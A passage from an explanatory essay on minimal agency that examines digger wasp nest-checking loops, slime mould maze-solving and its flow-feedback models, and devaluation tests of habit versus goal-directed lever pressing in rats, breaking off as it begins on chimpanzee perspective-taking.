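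| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, another colony | Went straight in, the first after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams, 1900 | One great golden digger (*Sphex ichneumoneus*) | Went straight in after about four repeats on each of two days, and seven on another |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repeats before going straight in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
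| Teschner, 1959 | One *Podalonia affinis* | Fifteen repeats, then seized the prey before Teschner could move it |
| Ribi and Ribi, 1979 | *Sphex cognatus* | "Several" repeats before going straight in |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 great golden diggers | Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten went straight in at some point, five gave up looking for the prey and four did not finish for other reasons |

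Jane Brockmann's trial was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen different places up to eight centimetres from the entrance, in random order, then put it back where the wasp had left it. The wasps always pulled it in from there. A wasp of this species was about as likely to repeat the visit throughout as to stop repeating it, so her results support neither the story nor its opposite.

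The simpler version of the story still circulates. *Case Study*, a teaching page from NC State, presents Fabre's test as a clear example of innate behaviour. It mentions that wasps of a related species vary, but Fabre found variation within the species he tested. The online Encyclopedia of Life tells the story about the great golden digger, the species in which the Peckhams saw the repetition end.

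The correction refutes the claim that all *Sphex* wasps behave like this, and it removes a popular piece of evidence that insects in general are rigid. Dennett later acknowledged, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, that the standard account was oversimplified. But even one wasp could still show that apparently thoughtful behaviour *can* be mechanical, provided that her forty repetitions are correctly interpreted as the product of a mechanism that involves no understanding of its purpose.

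### Reasons to go down again

The repeated visit may still serve a purpose. Fabre suspected that the wasp was checking for intruders. The Encyclopedia of Life notes that females will fight other wasps they meet in their burrow while bringing in prey, so a wasp carrying prey could be in danger if she has not looked first. Each time the experimenter moves the cricket, she has to leave the entrance to fetch it, and something could get in while she is away, although she goes only a few inches.

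Walter Teschner pointed out a more mundane reason for the repeated visits. Some wasps enter the burrow head first, turn round inside and come out facing the prey, ready to pull it in. For them, the visit is part of getting into position, and a wasp that skips it has to find another way to turn. The older reports do not make clear whether Fabre's wasps turned inside. The need to turn can't be the whole explanation, though, because some of Teschner's *Ammophila sabulosa* turned round above ground and still repeated the visit three or four times.

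Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck. Prey can easily lodge in the nest if a wasp pulls it in backwards, so it makes sense for the wasp to put it back in the right position and start again. She also listed six natural reasons why prey might be missing when a wasp comes back up. On sandy slopes, for example, caterpillars often slide away from the entrance, so wasps there naturally face something like Fabre's test.

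These explanations show why the visit would be useful, but not that the wasp knows why. Natural selection could favour wasps that go down whenever they have just put prey at the entrance, because those wasps lose fewer crickets, even if they don't take that benefit into account. Such a wasp would be a Darwinian creature in Dennett's ranking, at least in this part of her behaviour.

### Repetition as evidence against understanding

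How much the forty repetitions count against understanding depends on what a wasp that understood would do. A sensible driver who checks the mirrors before pulling out would check them again each time someone pushed the car back to the kerb, because the road might have changed. A few repeated visits are therefore weak evidence that the wasp doesn't understand what she is doing.

Forty repetitions are stronger evidence. By then the wasp has repeatedly found the burrow clear and still failed to get the cricket in. If she wanted the cricket stored and understood that going down alone kept delaying this, we would expect her to try something else. Other wasps of her species dragged the cricket straight in, so she was probably physically able to do the same, although Fabre's report does not rule out that her particular burrow made this difficult.

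Even so, the evidence is only about one step. A wasp in the loop still pursues a goal in the sense minimal agency requires, since she brings the prey back from wherever the experimenter puts it. She may also be much more flexible in other parts of her work. Gerard Baerends found that *Ammophila adriaansei*, which made up to twenty repeated visits in the caterpillar version of the test, looks after several nests at once. She first visits a nest without a caterpillar, then brings more or less food depending on what she found. Baerends showed this by changing the contents of artificial plaster nests. A single inspection affected how much the wasp brought for the rest of that day and even the next. This shows that an insect can be stuck in one routine and still use remembered information in another, though it does not establish that she has beliefs about her nests.

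Another of Fabre's experiments tests more directly whether the wasp understands her goal. He interrupted a wasp of a related species while she was sealing her burrow, opened the burrow and removed the prey with the egg on it. The wasp went inside, stayed for a few moments, came out and sealed the empty burrow as carefully as before. When Fabre checked nearly a week later, it was still sealed and empty.

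Sealing the burrow is hard to see as a sensible precaution, because there was nothing left to protect and the wasp did not come back to use it. The most natural explanation is that finishing one stage of the routine triggers the next, whether or not the egg is still there. But Fabre assumed that the wasp had noticed the egg was gone. If she had not, she was mistaken about what was in the burrow and might still have understood what sealing it was for.

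### Giving up as evidence for understanding

Brockmann's wasps left the loop in two ways. Ten pulled the prey in from a new position and stored it. Five stopped looking for it, which left the young without that meal. Giving up also ended the repetition, but it is no evidence that a wasp understands the goal.

It is also unclear whether persistence is a sign of intelligence or of its absence. In the 1920s and 1930s, Edward Reinhard and John Frisch described plugging three burrows of the great black wasp, *Sphex pensylvanicus*, and leaving for five days. They returned to find 252 paralysed katydids, relatives of crickets, in a heap below. Both men called this stupidity. Lechner watched the same species in Iowa for fifteen years and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Stubborn Tenacity of Female Sphex pensylvanicus* (2022). Lechner took katydids from wasps 56 times. The wasp flew off at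 once in three cases, made only a brief approach in six, and tried vigorously to get her prey back in the other 47.

One of Lechner's wasps twice recovered her katydid and flew it back to an entrance that was still blocked. After the third theft she left without it. Her persistence could be seen as determined or mindless, and her departure as good sense or failure. Lechner also concedes that the Iowa wasps might have left a similar heap if nobody had interfered with them. Without independent evidence of what the wasp expects, we can't tell much about her understanding from whether she stays or leaves.

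Pulling the prey straight in is more impressive because it solves the problem, but a very simple mechanism could produce it. If the wasp had a counter that cancelled the visit after a certain number of repeats, she would drag the prey in without having worked anything out. A fixed counter would cancel the visit after the same number of repeats every time, which does not fit the Peckhams' wasp, but a slightly unreliable one might.

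Habituation is a more realistic possibility. A response weakens when its trigger keeps recurring without consequence, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. If the sight of prey at the entrance gradually stops triggering the visit underground, the wasp will move on to the next step and pull the prey in. Habituation usually wears off with rest, so the visits should return the next day. The Peckhams' wasp did resume her visits, and on the last day she made seven before going straight in. If she had discovered that the visit was unnecessary, or even just learned that the shortcut worked, she would probably have used it sooner. This is only a hint, though, because it comes from a single wasp.

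Brockmann's results may not require a process that builds up over repeated trials. Nine of her wasps gave up or did not finish. If each of the other 22 had a 4 per cent chance of skipping the visit on every trial, regardless of what had happened before, its chance of making all fifteen visits would be 0.96¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. We would then expect about twelve persistent wasps, which is the number she observed. At the same rate, about one wasp in five would make forty visits in a row.

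The Peckhams' wasp skipped the visit within eight trials on three separate days. If the chance of skipping were a constant 4 per cent per trial, that would happen about one time in fifty. A constant chance also would not explain why Fabre's quick wasps lived in the same colony. Some wasps may skip the visit more readily than others, or wasps may become more likely to skip it as the trials go on. Neither possibility requires them to understand why skipping it helps.

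One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, is harder to explain in this way. She had brought a caterpillar to her nest on a steep slope six times, and each time it slid away before she could turn round and grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it to a point above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and then pulled it in. A counter or habituation can remove a step from a routine, but neither by itself supplies a new manoeuvre that works. Still, this was one wasp on one occasion, and she may have varied her grip until something succeeded. It would help to know how often other wasps on slopes try useless changes.

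A test to separate these explanations would vary whether the visit was worth making. Once a wasp had started to skip the visit, an experimenter could either leave signs of an intruder at the entrance of her burrow or create an equally strong disturbance unrelated to the burrow, such as a puff of air. If she understood the visit as a check, she should start inspecting again only after the signs of an intruder. Under habituation, either disturbance might bring the visits back, and under a simple counter neither should. Keijzer describes no trial of this kind. Even if the wasp responded only to the signs of an intruder, the experimenter would still have to rule out a simpler explanation, that wasps have inherited a separate tendency to go down whenever there are such signs.

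## The slime mould in the maze

Unlike the digger wasp, the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has no brain or neurons. It lives on damp, rotting wood. In its feeding stage, called the plasmodium, it is a single giant cell with many nuclei, and it can spread over several hundred square centimetres as a network of tubes. Fluid flows back and forth through the tubes, carrying nutrients and chemical signals.

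### Four routes between two blocks of food

In the best-known experiment on this organism, reported in *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism*, Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth (2000) cut a maze out of plastic film and laid it on agar gel. They put pieces of plasmodium in the corridors, and these spread and merged into one organism that filled the maze but avoided the dry plastic. They then placed a block of agar containing ground oat flakes at each of the two exits. Four routes connected the blocks, because the path split and rejoined in two places. Over several hours the mould withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes. Most of it gathered on the two blocks of food, connected by a single thick tube along the shortest route.

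The mould does not always take the shortest path. *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma, 2011) describes it as doing so in every experiment. But when Akita, Schenz and colleagues, including Nakagaki, repeated the test in the same maze, the mould often settled on a longer route (*Current reinforcement model reproduces center-in-center vein trajectory of Physarum polycephalum*, 2017). Only one of the four typical networks they picture follows the shortest route. This is partly because two of the alternatives differ in length by only about 2 per cent. The size of the organism and the amount of food also affected the result. In another maze, with more than 32,000 routes, Chris Reid and Madeleine Beekman found that the mould often built longer connections than it needed.

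A person with a map of the maze could rule out the dead ends, estimate the lengths of the four routes and pick one before taking a step. That would be planning, because the person would work out the consequences of several actions before acting. But the mould already occupied every corridor when the food arrived, so it didn't need to predict what lay along a route. A closer human equivalent would be a crowd that fills the maze and gradually thins out.

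### How flow changes the tubes

*A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2007) explains the result by a feedback between the thickness of a tube and the flow through it. The parts of the mould on the food contract rhythmically and push fluid through the tubes. A tube with a lot of flow gets thicker, which lets more fluid through, while a tube with little flow shrinks. The paper suggests that fast-moving fluid drags on the tube wall and lines up the protein fibres in it, but does not settle the exact chemistry.

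Their model, which they wrote up in 2006, treats the mould as a network of tubes. At any moment, one food source pumps in a fixed amount of fluid and the other takes it out. For a tube between junctions i and j, the flow is

Qᵢⱼ = (Dᵢⱼ / Lᵢⱼ)(pᵢ − pⱼ)

where L is the tube's length, p is the pressure at each end and D is its conductivity, which measures how easily fluid passes through a given length of it. D depends on the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide has sixteen times the conductivity. At every junction except the two food sources, as much fluid flows out as flows in. These conditions determine all the pressures and flows. The conductivities then change slowly:

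dDᵢⱼ/dt = |Qᵢⱼ|^μ − Dᵢⱼ

The left-hand side is the rate of change of D, in units that make the total flow 1. The first term on the right is the tube's growth in response to flow, and the second is its shrinkage. The exponent μ determines how sharply growth responds to flow.

This explains why the dead ends disappear. No fluid can pass through a dead end, so only the shrinking term is left, and the tube loses more than 99 per cent of its conductivity in five units of time. Tero and colleagues saw the same thing in a living mould shaped like a T. With food at the ends of two arms, the third arm soon disappeared.

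### Two tubes of lengths 1 and 2

Suppose that two tubes connect the same food sources. One has length 1, the other has length 2, and both start with D = 1/2. Let μ be 1. The tubes share both ends, so they have the same pressure difference and divide the flow in proportion to D/L. This is 1/2 for the short tube and 1/4 for the long one, so the short tube carries two thirds of the fluid and the long tube one third. Their conductivities therefore change at these rates:

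Short tube: 2/3 − 1/2 = +1/6

Long tube: 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6

If these rates hold for one unit of time, the conductivities become 2/3 and 1/3. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Step | D, short tube | D, long tube | Flow, short tube | Flow, long tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 8/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 8/9 | 1/9 | 16/17 | 1/17 |

The short tube has twice the conductivity of the long one after one step, four times after two and 1,024 times after ten. In the model itself, conductivity changes continuously, so the long tube shrinks somewhat more slowly, but after ten units of time it has only about half a per cent of the total conductivity.

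This happens because, when μ is 1, a tube grows only while the pressure difference is greater than its length. The difference starts at 4/3, which is enough for the short tube but not for the long one. As the short tube widens, it takes less pressure to push the same fluid through, so the difference falls towards 1 and the long tube keeps shrinking. Each tube responds only to its own flow, and no part of the mould measures the two lengths or chooses between them. The tubes do affect each other through the pressure they share, so one could call this a comparison.

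Tero and colleagues also tested a ring of living mould with routes of 13 and 42 millimetres between the food sources, and the shorter one survived. In the model, this outcome is certain only if μ is 1. If μ is less than 1, both tubes survive. If μ is greater than 1, only the tube that starts with the greater value of D^(μ−1)/L^μ survives, so the longer tube can survive if it starts out thick enough.

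Akita and colleagues think a μ of about 1.33 is more realistic, because at 1 the competition between nearly equal routes would take far longer than it does in the organism. At 1.33, a tube twice as long as the other would have to start about twice as wide to win. But a tube only 2 per cent longer would need to be just 2 per cent wider, so small chance differences in width could easily decide the outcome, which fits the mistakes that living moulds make.

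A planner with an imprecise sense of length would also confuse routes that differ by 2 per cent. A better test would start the mould with much thicker tubes along a clearly longer route. A planner that compared lengths should still choose the short route, whereas in the flow model with μ above 1 the long one can survive. Tero and colleagues produced this kind of mistake in a simulation by giving the shorter of two similar routes thinner tubes at the start.

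### What the proofs of optimality assume

Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved that when μ is 1, the flow in any network converges on the shortest route, however thick the tubes are at the start, as long as all of them are open and one route is shorter than the rest. They found a quantity that keeps falling until the network stops changing, and showed that the network can stop changing only when the flow is on a shortest route. The proof is about the equations, so it applies to the mould only to the extent that the equations describe the mould accurately.

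Proverbio and Giordano (2025), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, start from a different feature of the organism. Its responses to food and pressure are often stepwise: almost nothing happens until a stimulus reaches a certain strength. They model the mould as an electrical network in which each link carries current only when the voltage across it reaches a threshold. They prove that the whole flow ends up on the path where the thresholds add up to the smallest total:

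minimise Σ Vₖ|iₖ|

Here Vₖ is the threshold of link k and iₖ is the flow through it. The best path is therefore the one with the lowest total threshold, and it is also the shortest only if every stretch of the maze is equally hard to open up. The proof assumes a connected network, a steady inflow and perfectly sharp thresholds, which no physical system has. With slightly blurred thresholds, the flow comes close to the best path but can leave side branches, as real moulds do.

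When Proverbio and Giordano made the response proportional to the stimulus, the flow spread through the whole maze. They conclude that thresholds are necessary for the mould's abilities, but this seems too strong. In the 2007 model, flow is proportional to pressure and needs no threshold to start, yet the model still settles on the shortest route because its tubes change width, which the links in the proportional network can't do. The two models are more similar than they look, though, because the feedback in the 2007 model produces something very like a threshold over time. In the two-tube example, a tube lasts only if the pressure difference stays as high as its length.

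Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, describe the same process as the minimisation of a physical quantity. At any moment, the fluid divides among the tubes in the way that wastes the least energy through friction. More slowly, the tubes change so as to reduce the sum of this loss and the cost of maintaining them. For two routes a and b and a total flow I, the sum is

F = I² / (Dₐ/Lₐ + D_b/L_b) + c(LₐDₐ + L_bD_b)

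where c is the cost of upkeep. In the example above, with I and c both equal to 1, F is about 2.83 at the start. It would be 4 with only the long tube and 2 with only the short one, which is the lowest value possible.

This account takes as given the network of possible tubes and the points where fluid enters and leaves, so the experimenter has already set the problem. Solé and Pla-Mauri also point out that the principle of least action, a general principle of physics, strictly applies only to the fast division of the flow. The slow change in the tubes is a separate process that lowers F, and its exact form depends on further assumptions about costs.

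They mention several lifeless systems that find efficient paths, such as water seeping through porous ground and chemical waves spreading through a maze. Light is another example, since a ray bends as it enters water and so takes a quicker path than a straight line. Nakagaki's group found that the mould, which avoids bright light, does something similar. When its food sources lie on either side of the edge of a lit area, its tube bends at the edge so that more of it lies in the dark.

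The flow model accounts for the maze result without representing any route that the mould has not tried. The alternatives are real tubes with fluid in them, and the mould eliminates them by letting them shrink. This is a stronger reason to deny that the mould plans than the physics alone, since brains obey the same physical laws. The lack of a central controller would not be enough either, because researchers have found planning inside a game-playing neural network that has no separate planner.

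### The dispute over "cognition"

People disagreed about how to describe the experiment as soon as it was published. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where Nakagaki worked, announced it in *粘菌が迷路を最短ルートで解く能力があることを世界で初めて発見* (2000) as proof that a single-celled organism can have a high capacity for information processing, and attributed this capacity to the physical and chemical properties of the cell's contents. According to NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000), slime mould experts thought the result was far from remarkable.

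Reid, who has run many experiments on the organism, credits it with memory and decision-making. He defines memory as storing and retrieving information, and a decision as selecting an option based on features the organism can perceive. Neither definition requires neurons or planning. The mould leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and usually avoids places where it finds one. When Reid and colleagues put a U-shaped barrier between the mould and some sugar, the mould was much better at getting out of the trap on clean agar than on agar already covered in slime, where it could not detect its own trail. In other experiments, moulds that had been exposed to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals slowed down when a fourth exposure was due, even though the air did not change.

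Solé and Pla-Mauri deny that the maze result reflects "an intrinsic cognitive faculty". In their model, a loop that does not connect two different food sources decays, as a dead end does, because nothing drives fluid through it. They give the example of two branches that meet, form a loop and then shrink away, which looks as though the mould has recognised that there is no food and given up.

Much of this dispute is about words. Reid explains the maze result by the same feedback between flow and thickness that Solé and Pla-Mauri start from. Vincenzo Bonifaci and Kurt Mehlhorn have used both vocabularies. In 2011 they and Varma suggested that *Physarum* could be seen as a natural computer. *Physarum-Inspired Multi-Commodity Flow Dynamics* (2020), which they wrote with Facca and other colleagues, uses a stricter definition of computing, under which the mould does not compute. Both papers use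 the same equations for a single shortest path.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. In *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth suggested that interacting rhythms within the cell could explain how it finds the path. The 2007 model leaves these rhythms out when there are only two food sources, but Tero and colleagues expected to need them for larger networks. Researchers also disagree about how growth depends on flow and how much thresholds matter. Experiments could settle these questions, but none of the proposed mechanisms involves planning.

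The maze experiment therefore supports minimal agency, since the mould reaches food and adjusts to its surroundings, but it gives no reason to think the mould has beliefs about the routes. The flow model does not explain the mould's other abilities, such as slowing down before cold air is due. Reid suggests that the mould's internal rhythms may keep time, but nobody has tested this yet.

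## Rats pressing a lever for food

A hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After some practice, the rat presses steadily. It may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, which makes the press a goal-directed action. Or the press may be a habit, a learned response that the chamber triggers whether or not the rat still wants the pellet, much as people flick a light switch on entering a room during a power cut. One rat could press out of habit and another to get food, both at the same rate, and nobody could tell which was which by watching.

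A rat, unlike a slime mould, has a brain that could easily represent food, but that does not show that such a representation plays any part in its pressing the lever.

### Learning what to do, and learning what follows

In the 1890s, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by an action such as pulling a string or pressing a lever. The cats clawed, bit and squeezed until something worked, and they got out faster over repeated attempts (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). Thorndike concluded that they never understood why the box opened. According to his law of effect, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, which makes the animal more likely to respond that way again, but the animal learns nothing about the result itself.

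Some behaviour fits this theory well. In 1908, Carr and Watson shortened an alley in a maze that their rats knew thoroughly, and the rats ran into the end wall.

Edward Tolman thought that animals also learn what to expect. In 1930, he and Honzik ran rats through a maze of 15 linked T-junctions, with no food at the end for the first ten trials. Some of the rats found food there on the eleventh trial. On the twelfth, those rats made far fewer wrong turns and did about as well as rats that had always found food. Apparently they had already learned the layout and now had a reason to use it. Blaisdell points out that the new food might instead have strengthened the right responses directly, as the law of effect says. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change how much an animal wants a food without letting it discover the change by performing the action.

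### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave hungry rats two kinds of food, one that the rats earned by pressing a lever and another that arrived whatever they did. Then, with the lever out of reach, they made one group ill after it ate the earned food, until the rats would no longer eat it. They made the control group ill after it ate the free food. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had learned to avoid the earned food pressed less than the controls.

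Keeping the lever away during the illness matters because a rat that felt sick while pressing might learn to avoid the lever. The control group controls for other effects of illness, such as weakness or a general loss of appetite, which should affect both groups equally. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

None of the rats had pressed the lever and received a pellet that disgusted them. They had learned that pressing brought the pellet, and separately that the pellet was nasty, so the drop in pressing suggests they combined the two facts. Dennett's suggestion that a poisoned rat merely reacts to a smell does not easily explain the drop, since there were no pellets to smell. Any odour left in the chamber would have been much the same for both groups.

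In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla made the test more specific. Their rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar solution and the other for food pellets. After the rats came to associate one reward with illness, they mostly cut back on the action that had earned it, whereas a general reluctance to work would have reduced both actions.

### A stored value or a stored consequence

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward, describe the two kinds of control as model-free and model-based. A model-free learner stores a single number Q for each action in a situation, which is roughly the average reward it has had from that action. After each press, it moves Q towards the latest reward r:

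Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α determines how far Q moves. Q does not record what the reward was, so a change in the rat's taste for pellets cannot affect Q until the rat presses the lever again and eats one. Thorndike's habits, which store only the strength of a response, are simpler but have the same limitation.

A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. It combines them when it has to act:

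Value of pressing = Pr(pellet | press) × V(pellet)

If V(pellet) falls, the value of pressing falls at once.

Suppose that every press earned a pellet during training, that a pellet was worth 1 then and is worth 0 to a rat with an aversion, and that both learners adjust by a tenth of the error each time. The value they place on pressing during the test would be:

| Learner | Rat | At the start | After ten presses without pellets | After ten presses with pellets |
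|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | Aversion to the pellet | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model-free | Control | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Model-based | Aversion to the pellet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-based | Control | 1 | 0.35 | 1 |

The test has to withhold the pellets because, if the lever still delivered them, even a model-free rat with an aversion would learn from each disappointing pellet and soon press less than a control. Without pellets, model-free rats reduce their pressing at the same rate whether or not they have the aversion, and only model-based rats show a difference between the groups.

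### When practice produces a habit

The standard finding is that devaluation reduces pressing after moderate training but not after extensive training, when the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this result as a key check on models in which the brain has separate habit and goal-directed systems and another process arbitrates between them.

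The amount of practice needed to form a habit varies widely. About 360 rewarded presses can be enough when rats can press freely throughout a long session, according to Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. But Thrailkill, Trask and colleagues (2018), in *Stimulus Control of Actions and Habits*, found no habit after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses when rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. An aversion to the pellets still made these rats press less.

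Bouton, who took part in that work, noticed that only half of the tones had brought a pellet. So the team compared rats that earned a pellet during every tone with rats that earned one during half of them, keeping the number of rewarded presses the same. The rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, and the others did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

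Predictability may not be enough to produce habits, though. When a pellet becomes available exactly 60 seconds after the last one, rats are slow to form habits. *Sustaining temporal attention prevents habit expression during operant learning in rats* attributes this to the effort of keeping track of time. When the experimenters gave rats a cue that made timekeeping unnecessary, habits developed, although the reward was no more predictable.

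The way pressing earns food may also affect whether it becomes a habit. On a ratio schedule, a pellet comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, a pellet comes with the first press after a certain time. If that time averages 30 seconds, a rat pressing every two seconds gets a pellet about every 31 seconds, and one pressing every second gets one about every 30.5 seconds. Anthony Dickinson proposed that the weak link between effort and reward on interval schedules encourages habits.

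The evidence on ratio schedules conflicts, as Chevée, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*. Some studies found that long training on these schedules leads to habit, but Garr and colleagues reported in 2021 that goal-directed control lasted through extended training and even seemed to grow. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that earned a reward with every fifth press, after a lever slid into the chamber to start each trial. After one session, their pressing depended on the reward's value, but this sensitivity soon disappeared with further training. Bouton and colleagues later found that when the lever's arrival was the signal, habits formed even if only half of the trials brought food.

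Small changes can also undo a habit. In Bouton's experiments, a single session with sugar pellets instead of the usual grain, or grain instead of sugar, made habitual pressing depend on the pellet's value again. Moving the rat to a different chamber had the same effect. The rats must therefore have kept some knowledge of the outcome while pressing out of habit. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, which Perez and Dickinson adopted in a recent model, that a habit erases that knowledge.

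### Errors in both directions

A rat can fail the devaluation test without having a habit. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object that researchers usually infer a habit from finding no difference between groups, which could also mean that the animals were confused. To find positive evidence, they taught rats to press one lever during one signal and another lever during a second, both for the same sugar pellets. Rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as controls and still chose the lever that matched the signal, which confused rats would not have done. In a second experiment, one signal became unreliable. Pressing during that signal became sensitive to the aversion while pressing during the other remained habitual, so a single animal can have both goal-directed and habitual control in the same session.

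The experimenter may also fail to change what the rat wants. Dickinson and Dawson found that thirst affected rats' behaviour towards rewards such as sugar solution only if the rats had previously tasted those rewards while thirsty. Someone who did not know this could easily mistake the unchanged behaviour for a habit.

A drop in pressing can also be misleading. Chevée and colleagues gave 87 mice free access to food before testing to reduce its value. The mice pressed less in the second test session than in the first, whatever they had eaten beforehand, probably because they were learning that the lever no longer delivered food. Without a comparison between foods, the drop would have looked like evidence of goal-directed control.

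Even rats that clearly pass the test usually press less rather than stop altogether. Butterfill's teaching page *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes* concludes that goal-directed and habitual processes influence the same action at once. This is plausible, and Dickinson also suspected that the remaining presses were habitual. But a rat might also press a few times to see what happens, or because its aversion is incomplete, so the remaining presses don't measure how much of the behavior is habitual.

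### Different brain regions

Killcross and Coutureau (2003), in *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats*, found that damage to one part of the rat's prefrontal cortex impaired goal-directed control and spared habit, while damage to a neighbouring part did the reverse. Given this pattern, it is hard to maintain that a single process produces both. They concluded that the prelimbic region supports goal-directed pressing, and that the infralimbic region allows extended training to override it. Deeper in the brain, control seems to pass with practice from the inner part of the dorsal striatum to the outer part. Disrupting a region can also strengthen the kind of control it supports. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that inflammation in the inner part made rats more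 goal-directed.

Bouton and colleagues trained rats extensively on one action and moderately on another, then temporarily silenced either the infralimbic or the prelimbic region of the cortex. Silencing the infralimbic region reduced only the extensively trained action, and silencing the prelimbic region reduced only the moderately trained one. But devaluation tests showed that both actions were goal-directed at the time. The infralimbic region may therefore matter for well-practised behaviour in general, whether or not it is a habit.

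Goal-directed control may have separable parts. *Fractionating the all-or-nothing definition of goal-directed and habitual decision-making* cites a 1998 study in which damage to the insular cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation, but the rats still responded to changes in whether their actions produced the food. Either test alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about the region.

### Belief and desire, or an association

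Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action should be explained by mental states only if it results from a belief about what the action causes and a desire for the outcome. Both must be testable by experiment. The action should change when the outcome loses its value, and also when the action stops producing the outcome. In the model-based formula, Pr(pellet | press) represents the belief and V(pellet) represents the desire. A model-free learner combines them into one number, so it cannot revise one without the other.

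Devaluation tests the desire. To test the belief, Colwill and Rescorla gave rats free deliveries of one of the two rewards they were working for, and the rats cut back on the action that earned that reward. This makes sense if what matters to the rat is the difference its action makes:

Pr(pellet | press) − Pr(pellet | no press)

Free pellets raise the second probability, so pressing gains the rat less, even though each press works as well as before.

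Some apparently purposeful behaviour fails this kind of test. In 1979, Peter Holland played rats a tone before food arrived, but withheld the food if they went to the tray during the tone. They learned to approach the tray anyway. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe a pigeon that pecked at a visual signal for food even though each peck cancelled the food. After enough trials without food it stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, which made it resume pecking. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had suggested that animals in such experiments might get food often enough to go on believing that approach works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon resumed pecking because of food it got by not pecking, which is the opposite of what such a belief would predict.

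An action that passes both tests is clearly not a habit, but it may not require a belief either. Pressing the lever might just remind the rat of the pellet, and that thought might then encourage or discourage pressing, depending on whether the rat likes pellets. This association between a response and an outcome, together with a feeling about the outcome, would produce the devaluation result. If free pellets weakened the association, the same mechanism could also produce the result of the free-pellet test.

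The objection is strongest for actions performed right next to the food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made some rats ill right after drinking it and others six hours later, a delay that should have prevented an aversion. The next day, the rats made ill right after drinking performed the second action, but not the first, less than the other rats did. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar solution again since the illness.

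Balleine and colleagues think classical conditioning influences the last action before food, so signals of food attract or repel the rat whatever its actions achieve. On this account, if the rat performs that action less, this shows little about what it believes. The first action is better evidence of a desire, but that desire changes only when the rat tastes the sugar and finds that it no longer likes it. Robert Rescorla did find that rats could respond to devaluation without tasting the food again, though in his experiment nothing came between the action and the food tray.

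When an action passes both tests and classical conditioning does not explain it, the difference between an association and a belief may be less sharp than it seems. An association stores information, and a functionalist asks what that information does. If it specifies which action brings which food, changes when the facts change and guides the rat according to what the rat currently wants, it plays much of the role of a belief. On that view the rat is an intentional agent, at least while it is pressing for a pellet it wants. Someone who thinks a belief must represent pressing as the *cause* of the pellet, and not just as something that comes before it, will need more evidence.

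Blaisdell and three colleagues looked for such evidence in 2006. They taught rats that a light came before a tone and, separately, that it came before food. When the rats later heard the tone, they searched for food, as if they had inferred that the light had come on. When they produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever, they searched less, as if they understood that they had caused the tone. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that the experiment treated a lever press no differently from any other possible cause, so it did not establish that rats understand their actions as interventions.

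Butterfill separates this dispute from the question of whether rats act for reasons. In *Two kinds of purposive action*, acting purposively means only fitting one's actions to a purpose in whatever way one can, which infants, dogs and rats all do. A rat could have a belief about the lever and a desire for the pellet without considering whether the belief was justified or the desire worth having, and no devaluation test requires the rat to consider either question.

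## Chimpanzees that seem to know what others see

A low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one face each other across a room with two pieces of food between them. One piece is in the open, and the other is behind a barrier that hides it from the dominant. When the chimpanzees can enter, the low-ranking one tends to go for the hidden piece. A person who did this would probably be thinking about what the rival could see. The chimpanzee may be doing the same, or it may just leave food alone when nothing blocks the line between the food and a dominant's eyes.

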